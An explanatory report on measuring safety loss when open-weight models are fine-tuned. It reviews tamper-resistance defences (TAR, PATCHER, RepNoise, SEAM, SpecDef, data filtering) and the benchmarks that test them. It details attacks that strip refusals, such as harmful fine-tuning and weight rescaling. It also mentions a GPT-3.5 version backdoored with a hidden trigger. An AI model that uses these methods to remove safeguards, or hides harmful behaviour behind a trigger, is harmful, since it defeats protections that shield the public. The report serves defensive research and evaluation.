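If the adaptation had made no difference, the 29 changes should have split roughly evenly. A split at least as lopsided as 27 to 2 would happen by chance less than twice in a million tests, so the adaptation has almost certainly weakened the refusals.

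The interval accounts only for chance in which questions the testers chose. It doesn't account for a biased judge, badly chosen questions or randomness in the model's answers. Testers should ask each question several times to measure that randomness. Training is random too. Fraser and colleagues trained the same model twice on the same data with the same settings and got harmful-compliance scores of 0.73 and 0.82. A pass for one training run is therefore weak evidence that the next will pass, and the developer has to test each new version.

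A perfect score can also mislead. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers in 300 trials. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of passing all 300. The test therefore just rules out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence, but not rates slightly below it. At such a rate, if users made 10,000 such requests a year, the model would give nearly 100 harmful answers.

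If a model doesn't fail in n independent trials, that rules out only failure rates above about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes around 3,000 trials without a failure. The same calculation applies to each subject separately. If only 50 of the questions concern biological weapons, a model with a perfect score on them could still have a failure rate of up to about 6% on that subject. Asking 30 questions ten times each doesn't count as 300 independent trials, because the model may fail on a question outside those 30.

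The parties should agree on the pass mark before anyone sees the results. They might, for example, reject any version whose refusal rate on severe harms could plausibly have fallen by more than 1 percentage point. The model in the example fails that test, because even the low end of the interval for its drop is 2.9 points.

### Repairing the damage

The simplest repair is to mix safety examples into the training data, as Microsoft did for MAI-DS-R1. In the 2023 experiments, adding 500 safety examples to the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to 19.7%, still far above the original 5.5%. Adding 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%. A developer who mixes in safety examples should therefore still run the test.

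Repairing the model after training worked better for Guo and colleagues. Ten safety examples were enough to reduce harmful compliance to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Most measures of ability held steady, though one model lost more than 10 points on a reading test. A model that refuses everything would also score 0%, so the testers must repeat the harmless questions. They should also use new severe-harm questions, in case the repair worked only on those in the first test.

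Other methods try to limit the damage during training. Besides using an adapter, developers can penalise large changes to the first few words of a response, as Qi, Panda and colleagues did to make refusals more durable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking one set of internal patterns throughout training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero.

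For language adaptation, developers can also merge the adapted model's weights with those of another model. *BYOL* (2026) found that merging helped preserve the original model's behaviour on bias and toxicity in English, but warns that it is unlikely to guarantee safety in other languages. Even with these repairs, someone still has to write safety examples in the local language.

If the repairs fail, the developer can still return to the saved original and make the change through instructions and retrieval.

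### Who should run the test

The developer is best placed to test for severe harms because it has both versions of the model and staff who can safely handle questions about weapons. But it also wants to keep the customer, and it may not have anyone who speaks the local language well enough to notice a slur.

The ministry can find those people, and it should write the questions about the intended change. It should not be the only judge of factual accuracy or the treatment of minorities, since a government that mistreats a minority is unlikely to mark its own view of that minority as a failure. An official compliance check, such as the ones in China and Russia, cannot replace this test, since a model could pass the check because of the same change that should worry the developer.

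An outside organisation should therefore run those two parts of the test, with native speakers who include members of the minorities concerned. It needs access to both versions, a budget that doesn't depend on the result, and the right to publish its findings, leaving out the dangerous questions. It should also keep some questions secret from both parties so that nobody can train the model to pass. Outsiders can test an open-weight model without permission. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), for example, selected 14 public fine-tuned models to compare with the models they came from. For a closed model, the contract has to guarantee access to both versions before the adaptation begins.

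Even a well-run test can miss deliberate cheating. In 2023, researchers built a version of GPT-3.5 that gave harmful answers to only 4.2% of ordinary test questions, but to 63.3% when the questions contained a hidden signal. Catching this kind of hidden behavior takes tests designed for a determined attacker. A customer that holds the weights could also pass the test honestly and then retrain the model. The tester should record a digital fingerprint of the exact weights it tested, and its approval should cover only those weights.

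## Training safeguards to survive later fine-tuning

Developers can't stop someone who holds a model's weights from retraining them, but before release they can try to modify the weights so that hostile training fails or needs far more than the few dozen steps that usually remove ordinary refusals.

### TAR and its simulated attacker

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a two-stage method that is the usual point of comparison in this field.

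Stage one installs a safeguard that doesn't have to resist tampering. To suppress knowledge of a dangerous subject, the team trained the model to produce random patterns of internal activity on text about that subject and to process other text as before. To protect refusals, they started with a model that already refused.

Stage two is a loop:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on harmful examples for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
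2. At several points along the way, measure how well the safeguard is holding in the copy.
3. Work out which small changes to the copy's weights would make the safeguard hold better, and apply those changes to the original.
4. Change the original a little more so that it keeps its ability on ordinary text.
5. Throw the copy away and start again.

In the third step, TAR simplifies the calculation by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and assuming that a change that helps when made after the shift also helps when made before it. An exact calculation would trace how each original weight influenced all 64 steps of the attack, which would take too much computation for a model with billions of weights.

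The whole procedure tries to solve this problem:

minimise over θ: λ_TR · E_{attack ~ A_train} [ L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

- θ is the full set of weights, and attack(θ) is what those weights become after a simulated attack.
- A_train is the collection of attacks used in training, and E means the average over attacks drawn from it.
- D_TR is a set of examples on the forbidden subject. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is a number that is low when the attacked model is still safe.
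- D_retain is ordinary text. L_retain is low when the model still predicts that text well and its internal activity stays close to what it was after stage one.
- λ_TR and λ_retain set the balance between the two goals. For biology the team used 4 and 1.

The results depended heavily on the choice of L_TR. When the team tried maximising the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply for the first few steps, after which it fell as usual. Maximising entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its predictions over all possible next tokens, worked better. A model at maximum entropy gives every token the same probability, and TAR eventually kept the simulated attacker close to that state for the whole attack. For refusals, L_TR rewards the attacked copy for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

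Tamirisa and colleagues revised the paper heavily before publishing it in 2025, so the later figures are the ones to use. They tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with multiple-choice questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which covers expert knowledge close to the dangerous kind. A model that guessed would score about 25%. The table compares TAR with its best-performing rival, an unlearning method called LLMU. The last column shows scores on a general knowledge test that leaves out subjects related to WMDP.

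| Subject | No safeguard | LLMU after attacks | TAR after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

These figures are averages over many attacks, and the results varied widely. In biology, 18 of the 26 attacks left the score at 30% or below, but four brought it back to 60% or more. TAR was less reliable against attacks that trained an adapter instead of all the weights, and against some unfamiliar learning rates (the size of each training step). The weakness against adapters is a serious gap, because adapter attacks also require the fewest resources.

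TAR seems to protect best against the kinds of attack used in its training. One kind, which trains the model on harmless text and then on biology, originally restored the score to 58.7%. When the team added a short version of this attack to the training loop, the figure fell to 29.7%.

The paper's main claim became weaker between versions. The 2024 abstract claimed that the safeguards survive "thousands of steps" of fine-tuning, and the paper described 28 test attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The published version claims "hundreds" in its abstract and describes 26 attacks for biology and 24 for each of the other subjects, most of them 500 steps long. Outside researchers had found problems, which the team traced to two mistakes. The team's "ordinary" text contained a lot of material on the forbidden subject, and a software fault made the test attacks present their examples in orders already used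 in TAR's training. After the team corrected both mistakes, the safeguard held for 500 steps however the examples were shuffled, but at 1,000 steps the result depended on the shuffle, which an attacker can easily change.

TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by 10.6 percentage points on average, a loss few developers would accept in a product. The refusal version reduced a conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10 and added little protection. After fine-tuning attacks, prompts designed to trick the model got harmful answers 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training.

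The results for benign fine-tuning are more encouraging. When the team trained the biology-safeguarded model on economics texts, its economics score rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on the dangerous biology questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The chemistry version gave a similar result. But when TAR defeats an attack, the model's general ability collapses too, and the team warns that honest users could trigger this by accident if forbidden material gets into their data. A ministry training on tenancy law faces little risk, but a health ministry training on guidance about dangerous infections would have to check its texts closely.

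### Stronger simulated attackers

TAR trains a model against simulated attacks of 64 steps, but a real attacker can take thousands. Tamirisa and colleagues varied the length from 8 to 64 steps and found that training against longer attacks helps. However, TAR runs a new attack for every update, so lengthening the attacks soon requires too much compute.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), published in June, gets round this by reusing each attack. Its method, PATCHER, fine-tunes a copy on harmful examples for 300 steps and records the total shift in the weights, δ. It then trains the original for 1,000 steps with δ held fixed:

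minimise over θ: α · L(θ + δ; D_safe) + (1 − α) · L(θ; D_safe)

D_safe is a set of safe responses and L is the ordinary prediction loss on them. The first term trains the model to respond safely even after the shift, and the second trains it to respond safely without it. The researchers set α to 0.5 because the model sometimes became incoherent at 1. They simulate a new 300-step attack every 1,000 updates, for 15 cycles. This takes 4,500 attack steps in total, whereas simulating a new attack for each of the 15,000 updates would take 4.5 million.

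Suppose a refusal depends on one weight staying above zero, and the simulated attack lowers that weight by 3. PATCHER's first term then pushes the weight well above 3 in advance. An attacker who can lower it by 10 can still remove the refusal, so the method makes an attack harder but doesn't rule one out.

The abstract reports relative reductions of 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% in the rate of harmful answers on three sets of test prompts. On the first set, the defense lowered the rate after an attack from 56.0% to 18.2%. The attack fine-tuned the model for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems. The defended model still learned the mathematics, and it was also harder to trick with prompts alone.

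Other results are weaker. When the harmful examples came from a source unlike the one used in training, the rate fell only from 76.1% to 71.4%. PATCHER also weakened as the attacker's data set grew, and simulating attacks longer than about 300 steps helped little more. The main experiments used a model with only 1.5 billion weights. In most of them, ordinary safety training came second and TAR did far worse, but the team that built PATCHER ran the comparison.

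PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training. A parallel version cut this to 1.55 times but needed about 2.6 times the memory. Either version would add little to what a developer has already spent on pretraining.

### Scrambling the model's picture of dangerous text

Representation noising (RepNoise) trains a model to make its representations of harmful text, the internal activity that the text produces, close to random noise. If the later layers of the network can't use these representations, the model can't answer questions about the text, and fine-tuning might have little information from which to restore that ability.

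Circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, is more selective. As a baseline in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained adapters at six layers to keep the model's internal activity unchanged on ordinary text and make it perpendicular to the original activity on dangerous text. For example, if a dangerous text used to produce the activity (3, 4), circuit breaking might change it to (4, −3). Multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results gives 12 − 12 = 0, so a later layer that detects the old pattern would get no signal from it.

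But (4, −3) is as strong a signal as (3, 4). A little training could adapt the later layers to use the new pattern or convert it back to the original, which may be why circuit breaking is so fragile. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their circuit-broken models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats, the safeguard quickly stopped working. They also tried adding latent adversarial training, which simulates an attacker who disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its weights. Overall, the combination performed about as well as circuit breaking alone.

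Deliberate attacks remove safeguards even more effectively. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, counted the training steps needed to bring safeguarded models back to 60% on the WMDP biology questions. At one common learning rate, this took about 30 steps for RepNoise, 23 for representation rerouting and 66 for TAR. A Llama model with no such safeguard, which started below 50%, needed 20.

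These methods at least take little compute to apply, and they reduce a model's ability less than TAR does. On the conversation test, the model scored 8.0 with representation rerouting, compared with 8.1 for the original. These methods suit a model that stays on the developer's servers, where nobody else can retrain it.

### Models that break when misused

Some researchers accept that an attacker will manage to train the model, so they try to make the resulting model useless. Henderson and colleagues proposed such "self-destructing" models in 2023 and demonstrated the idea on a small, older-style language model. A newer method, SEAM, applies the idea to chat models.

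SEAM relies on gradients. A gradient is the list of directions, one for each weight, in which a loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g_h be the gradient for harmful text, g_b the gradient for ordinary text, and η the learning rate. One step of harmful training then changes the loss on ordinary text by roughly

−η (g_h · g_b)

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. In a normal model, the two gradients often have little to do with each other, and harmful training leaves general ability mostly intact. SEAM trains the model until they point in opposite directions. If their lengths are 2 and 3, the product is −6, so a step with η = 0.1 raises the loss on ordinary text by 0.6. The better the attacker does at teaching harm, the worse the model gets at everything else.

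*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes the two other parts of SEAM's loss. One makes harmful text harder for the model to predict from the start, and the other preserves safe responses.

An attacker who ruins the model loses only the computing time, because they still have the original file and can simply try again with different settings. Mixing ordinary text into the harmful data may also preserve the model's general ability. Honest customers risk triggering the defence by accident, as they do with TAR. A customer whose data happens to resemble the harmful examples could pay for a training run and get back a model that can no longer write sentences.

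### Slowing training down

A different family of methods leaves the model's behaviour exactly as it is and changes only how it responds to training. The idea works even for a model with a single weight, w, and the loss

L(w) = h·w²/2

The best value of w is 0, and h measures how sharply the loss curves around it. The gradient is h·w, so a training step with learning rate η gives

new w = w − η·h·w = (1 − η·h)·w

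Each training step multiplies w by 1 − η·h, so training converges only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which means the learning rate η must be below 2/h. With h = 1 and η = 0.1, the factor is 0.9, and w shrinks from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81. With h = 100 and the same learning rate, the factor is −9, so w goes from 1 to −9 to 81 and reaches about 3.5 billion after ten steps.

The attacker can undo this by cutting η to 0.001, which brings the factor back to 0.9. The attacker can also rewrite the model in terms of u = 10w, which turns the loss 100·w²/2 into u²/2, so the curvature is 1 again and the old learning rate works.

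Large models are harder to fix because their loss is steep in some directions and shallow in others. A learning rate small enough for the steep directions makes almost no progress along the shallow ones, and very small steps are lost to rounding error. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues used this to build a defence called spectral deformation, or SpecDef. It picks a few layers, multiplies the strongest components of their weights by a large number α, and inserts an extra layer next to each that divides by the same amount.

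A model with two weights, a and b, that outputs b·a·x shows the effect. Changing the weights from a = 1 and b = 1 to a = 1,000 and b = 0.001 leaves every output the same. But for an input of 1 and a squared-error loss, the curvature in the direction of b is proportional to a², so it rises by a factor of 1,000,000.

The team first applied SpecDef to a Llama 3.1 8B model from which another method had already removed biology knowledge. With α at 10,000, every attempt to retrain the model made it collapse, at every learning rate they tried and even with more sophisticated training algorithms. Protecting refusals required a higher α. Of the values the team tested, only 1,000,000 made every harmful training run collapse. Ordinary test scores changed by about a percentage point or less, even at far higher values of α. The method is also quick to apply, taking under 15 seconds to modify ten layers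 of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

The method is unsuitable for localisation, however, because it blocks all training, including harmless training such as a ministry teaching the model a dialect.

The same paper proves that the defence can't stop a capable attacker. If α is 1,000,000, the attacker can split each affected layer into three, each with a factor of 100 (since 100³ = 1,000,000), so that no single layer is steep enough to wreck training. In general, splitting each of n layers into k reduces the largest factor M to its k-th root and adds at most (k − 1)·n layers, so the attacker's work grows only in proportion to k. The proof covers any defence that works by raising curvature in this way, under fairly standard assumptions about the network.

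In the team's own trial on a model with 360 million weights, undoing the strongest deformation meant enlarging the model about tenfold. Memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, which still fits on a good gaming graphics card, and each step took just under three times as long. A tenfold increase in a very large model would be a real obstacle, though hardly for a state. Shrinking the steep layers failed because it flattened the shallow directions as well. The team also concede that an attacker who spots the inserted layers could remove them by multiplying them into the neighbouring layers.

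Attackers can use the same trick to speed training up. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, removed one ability from a small language model. Retraining restored it in 280 steps, but took only 25 when the weights were first rescaled in a way that left every output unchanged. This was a single pair of runs, but it fits the theory in both papers. The February paper quantifies the effort needed to undo a slowdown. The October paper's conclusion is that a guarantee of slow retraining has to hold for the fastest-training arrangement of the weights that an attacker can reach with little effort, whatever arrangement the developer published.

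One option is to make some of the weights inaccessible to attackers. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes a design in which the developer publishes most of the model for anyone to train but protects a small safety-critical part, for example by encrypting it. The analysis excludes attackers who delete, bypass or replace the protected part, on the grounds that this takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That exclusion may be reasonable for a careless customer, but a determined one would try those attacks first.

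### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

All the methods described so far start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered that material out of the training data, and their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning.

Their filter has two parts, a keyword search and a small classifier. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats, then searched the pretraining data for documents containing at least two of those terms. About 8.42% of the total did. The strict version of the filter removed all of these documents. A less strict version sent some of them to the classifier and kept those classified as harmless. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general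 tests.

Unlike circuit breaking, the filter remained effective after benign fine-tuning. Training the filtered models on Wikipedia articles did not increase their knowledge of biological threats. This may be the most useful result in the field for a developer that wants customers to adapt its weights freely.

The main drawback of filtering is that the developer has to decide what counts as dangerous before pretraining. Filtering can't help with a finished model, and changing that decision later means retraining from scratch. Adding circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using dangerous information in the prompt, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. The team also tried teaching the models false biology, but this worked no better than filtering alone and often raised their scores on the dangerous questions.

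In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the central finding. They point out that a model with no trace of some knowledge can still acquire it quickly. For example, if a model outputs a·x when the right answer is x, and a is 0, it always outputs 0, which reveals nothing about the answer. When x is 1 or −1, the loss is (a − 1)²/2, so its gradient at a = 0 is −1, and one step with a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1. The model lacked only the right value of a. A filtered model trained on plenty of ordinary biology could similarly need little further training to learn what was filtered out.

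They then retested the *Deep Ignorance* models. Language models decide which earlier words matter by multiplying "queries" by "keys", so multiplying the query weights by 8 and dividing the key weights by 8 changes no output. After 293 steps of training on biology questions, the filtered model answered 58.5% of them correctly in its published form and 69.3% when rescaled. The unfiltered model answered 68.9% correctly. The paper concludes that filtering "may have little to no tamper-resistance effect" once one allows for such rescaling.

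This goes further than the evidence. On questions it had not trained on, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0%, six points below the unfiltered one, though that gap is uncertain because each model had only three runs. Only the filtered model got the boost from rescaling, and an attacker could presumably rescale both. Training for 293 steps on test questions is also a very different attack from training for 10,000 steps on scientific papers. But the retest does show that a step count means little without the exact settings of the attack. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues found much the same in February, when the filtered model failed to reach 60% on the WMDP questions in 510 steps at one learning rate but reached it in about 126 steps at a rate three times as high.

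### Missing knowledge, refusals and values

Filtering is the only one of these methods that keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model. TAR, circuit breaking and unlearning also aim to keep a model from answering questions about weapons, but they only suppress knowledge already in the model. A developer that says its model "lacks" dangerous knowledge should therefore say whether it filtered that knowledge out of the training data or suppressed it afterward.

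Refusals are harder to defend than either. A model that declines to write a threatening letter is still able to write one, so an attacker only has to train it to comply. In biology, for example, TAR removed more than three quarters of the advantage over guessing that attackers would otherwise have had, but on refusals it cut the rate of harmful answers by less than nine percentage points. PATCHER did much better on refusals, but only against familiar kinds of data and in small models.

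Values have the least protection. Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these methods can keep a model even-handed about a disputed border, or fair to a minority, after a customer has trained it to be otherwise. Filtering can't protect these values, because a model needs information about a minority's language, religion and history to serve its members. Filtering could therefore support OpenAI's red line on weapons of mass destruction, but the red lines on persecution and mass surveillance depend on the model refusing to help.

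## Testing whether a safeguard survives tampering

A claim that a safeguard survives tampering means little unless it specifies the kind of tampering. A TL-15 rating for a safe, for example, certifies that the safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover explosives or longer attacks. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) uses this example to argue that claims about AI safeguards should be just as specific.

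A credible test report should state:

- What the attacker can reach. A customer of a fine-tuning service can only supply examples, while someone who holds the weights can also edit them directly or disturb the model's internal activity.
- The attacker's budget, in money, computing power and skilled staff.
- The attacker's data, including how closely it resembles the data used to train the defence.
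- How many settings the testers tried, and how often they repeated each one.
- What counts as success. A model that answers every harmful request with gibberish is no use to an attacker.

Developers rarely state how much effort an attacker was allowed when they tested a safeguard. AI safety tests typically report how often attacks succeed within a fixed number of queries, which hides large differences in effort. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) contrasts this with older branches of computer security, which rate a system by its "work factor", the computing effort needed to break it. When the researchers counted computing operations instead of queries, the effort needed to breach a model varied up to about fivefold with the kind of harm.

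Computing for a fine-tuning attack costs roughly the price of one training step times the number of steps times the number of attempts. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the 10,000 steps in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments cost about $200, or two cents a step. Forty attempts of that length would cost about $8,000. The experiments used small models, though, and the post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed changes as models grow.

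### How small changes reversed earlier claims

A study by Qi, Wei and colleagues, first released in 2024, re-examined two early defences, RepNoise and TAR. The team mostly used the kinds of attack that the developers said their defences could resist, and changed one detail of the tests at a time.

Qi and colleagues first examined the order of the training examples. The makers' test software always used the same order, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates they tried on RepNoise, the most successful run left the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one. TAR had held its model's score on dangerous biology questions to about 25%, the level of guessing. The best of five runs raised that score above 60% for each of the three attacks they repeated on TAR. The makers' published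 results fell within the range of the new ones, so the makers had not misreported anything, but they could not see how much the outcome varied because their software kept the order fixed.

Attackers are much more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. If a single run breaks a safeguard 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of five independent runs breaks it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

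The attacks also succeeded more consistently when the team replaced the makers' training software with a widely used library. A minor change to the training settings made one attack on TAR succeed every time. Even without an attack, an early TAR model scored close to guessing in the standard format but above 45% when the testers presented the same questions as a chat and graded the full answers. The makers fixed this in their next version, but that version was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

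Training the RepNoise model on only 100 harmless examples largely restored its harmful answers. This is the most worrying result for localisation because it means a ministry could break the safeguard by accident.

Qi and colleagues also criticise how the TAR paper reported its results. The original headline figure for biology was an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same method and data set with different settings. An average reflects the expected result of one attack picked at random, but a real attacker can try several and keep the best model.

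The problem extends beyond these two papers. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other researchers attack them, the best defences last only several hundred steps.

### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues released TamperBench in February 2026 to put different models and defences through the same attacks. They tested 21 open-weight models with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. They used nine kinds of tampering:

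- Two use harmless fine-tuning, as a careless customer might.
- Six use harmful examples. One of these trains the model in another language, and three are adapted from attacks designed to slip past the checks on a developer's fine-tuning service.
- One disturbs the model's internal activity while it runs.

For each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning method, software searched through 40 combinations of settings. An automatic judge scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. A set of 140 difficult multiple-choice questions measured general ability. The reported result was for the most harmful version that had lost no more than 10% of its ability.

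That limit keeps broken models out of the results. Without it, the search found a version of one defended model that the judge rated as harmful but whose score on the general questions had fallen from 40% to 0%.

The table shows results for five models with 8 billion weights. "Chat" versions have been through post-training, and Triplet is a defence that extends circuit breaking.

| Model | Average harm score after malicious tampering | Harm score after the worst attack |
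|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, base | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 8B, chat | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat, with Triplet | 0.52 | 0.87 |

Each of the 21 models reached a harm score of roughly 0.7 or higher under at least one attack. Triplet, which Hossain and colleagues consider perhaps the best of the five defences, reduced the average score by a third but barely changed the worst case. It would therefore hinder an attacker who tries only one method but would not stop one who tries them all. Triplet had almost no effect on the model's general ability. However, its harm scores rose sharply when the team let the attacker reduce the model's ability by up to 20% instead of 10%.

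TAR reduced the worst case the most, from 0.88 to 0.67. But hardly anyone would license the TAR model, because even before any attack it answered only 16% of the general questions correctly, compared with 44% for the same model without TAR. Each question had ten options, so guessing would get about 10%. Roughly 8 points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

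A model can also get a low harm score because it is incompetent. After tampering, the smallest Qwen base model refused about as often as the largest, but it scored lower because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing. The two Llama models in the table differ for a similar reason. Once tampering had removed their refusals, the chat version wrote better answers to harmful requests than the base version.

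A government choosing a model to adapt should look first at the harmless fine-tuning results. After that training, the chat version of Qwen3 8B had an average harm score of 0.34, while the Llama 3 8B models ranged from 0.41 to 0.62. Malicious training in another language did about as much damage as malicious training in English.

In a later version of the benchmark, the team strengthened several attacks and tried a second automatic judge. Under that judge, Triplet averaged 0.70, not far below the undefended model's 0.76, while TAR averaged 0.41. Triplet's lead may therefore depend on the choice of judge, the strength of the attacks or both.

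In TamperBench, a 10% limit on lost ability is also hard to apply precisely, because a score of 44% on 140 questions has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. TamperBench tested refusals, not models that had never learned the dangerous material, and it tried all five defences on a single model. These results don't show how a model a hundred times larger would do.

Even a test that covers nine kinds of tampering leaves some out. In May 2026, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reported that two recent defences fail against simple, well-known attacks. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that safeguards designed to resist harmful fine-tuning are also brittle against tampering that needs no training.

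### TamperTest and the model that breaks

TamperBench measures a model after an attack. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) also measures it during the attack, and argues that a model whose safeguard lasts 400 steps is more resistant than one whose safeguard fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state.

They fine-tuned 11 models on biology data for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps. Safety, S, is the share of dangerous biology questions that the model gets wrong. Capability, C, is its average share of correct answers on three general tests. The score multiplies the two at each checkpoint and takes the area under the resulting curve. Dividing that area by the length of the attack, T, gives a number between 0 and 1:

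score = (1/T) · ∫₀ᵀ S(t) · C(t) dt

Suppose testers measure two models at the start, middle and end of an attack. These numbers are invented.

| | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: safety | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Model A: capability | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Model A: product | 0.570 | 0.360 | 0.116 |
| Model B: safety | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Model B: capability | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
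| Model B: product | 0.570 | 0.190 | 0.048 |

Joining the points with straight lines means that the start and end count half as much as the middle:

- Model A: (0.570/2 + 0.360 + 0.116/2) / 2 ≈ 0.35
- Model B: (0.570/2 + 0.190 + 0.048/2) / 2 ≈ 0.25

Model A scores higher, although the attacker ends up with a capable model that helps with dangerous biology. Model B gives the attacker nothing useful, but its score falls because the formula penalizes lost capability as much as lost safety.

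A developer worried about bioweapons should reverse this ranking and prefer Model B, which is less useful to an attacker. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) points out that an attacker needs a model that both complies and remains capable, so a defence succeeds if it prevents either. A rough measure of a model's value to the attacker is (1 − S) × C. For Model A, this reaches 0.80 × 0.58, or about 0.46, by the end. For Model B, it never exceeds 0.05 × 0.60, or 0.03.

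Customers need a model they can fine-tune without ruining it, which is one argument for the TamperTest ranking. But harmful training is a poor test of this, because a model could collapse when someone trains it on dangerous biology and still learn tenancy law well. Testers should measure whether customers can safely fine-tune a model separately, using harmless data.

A better reason to be wary of Model B is that an attacker who starts again from the original file may find settings that remove the safeguard without breaking the model. A collapse should therefore count as a successful defence only if the testers searched as widely as the assumed attacker would and still couldn't avoid it. TamperBench comes closer to this standard because it discards the broken models and reports the worst result among the rest. Dahlgren and Muhamed used one learning rate throughout, though they varied the data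 and, for one model, the number of examples in each training step.

Their actual results show the same problem. The TAR model came last with 0.145 (their text also gives 0.161), while an undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. TAR's safety averaged 0.917 over the attack, so the model got only about 8% of the dangerous questions right. Guessing on four-option questions would get 25%. The model must often have failed to give a valid answer, so part of its apparent safety came from a general breakdown.

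An undefended model can also score well without resisting the attack. If it correctly answers half the dangerous questions and 65% of the general ones, and the attack changes neither rate, it scores 0.50 × 0.65 = 0.325, which would have placed third in the published ranking. The top model, Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini, scored 0.358 with no special defence. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully prepared training data may explain the score.

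Small differences in the ranking are not reliable. The best of the three defended models, which used latent adversarial training, beat the undefended Llama by 0.005, but changing the number of examples in each training step moved the undefended model's score by 0.022.

A single score makes models easy to rank, but a developer deciding whether to release one would learn more from three separate results: the model's ability before any attack, its ability and refusals after harmless fine-tuning, and the most capable harmful version that the testers could make.

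### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025, it assumed that attackers would remove the model's refusals and tested how dangerous the result would be. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers acted as this attacker, using the company's own reinforcement learning software.

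Researchers reduced a model's refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly 0% while preserving its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology, with web browsing, and another for cyberattacks.

The biology results show how much the model's safety had depended on refusals. The released model scored about zero on one set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. The retrained model did better than human experts on the same questions, but still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

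Training made little difference in cybersecurity. The model had never refused those tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because it planned poorly and used tools clumsily. It solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints, and the researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles.

OpenAI based its decision on two comparisons. The retrained model generally did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold. On most biology tests, some other open-weight model already did about as well as gpt-oss. The researchers hadn't retrained those other models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do.

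But comparing each new model with existing ones can justify a series of small increases in danger that add up to a large one. The researchers themselves warn about this and say developers should also consider absolute risk. They also list ways a real attacker might do better, such as collecting more data, building better tools or training the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

In an outside review, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's method for judging whether malicious fine-tuning could raise the model to the "High" threshold. It did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

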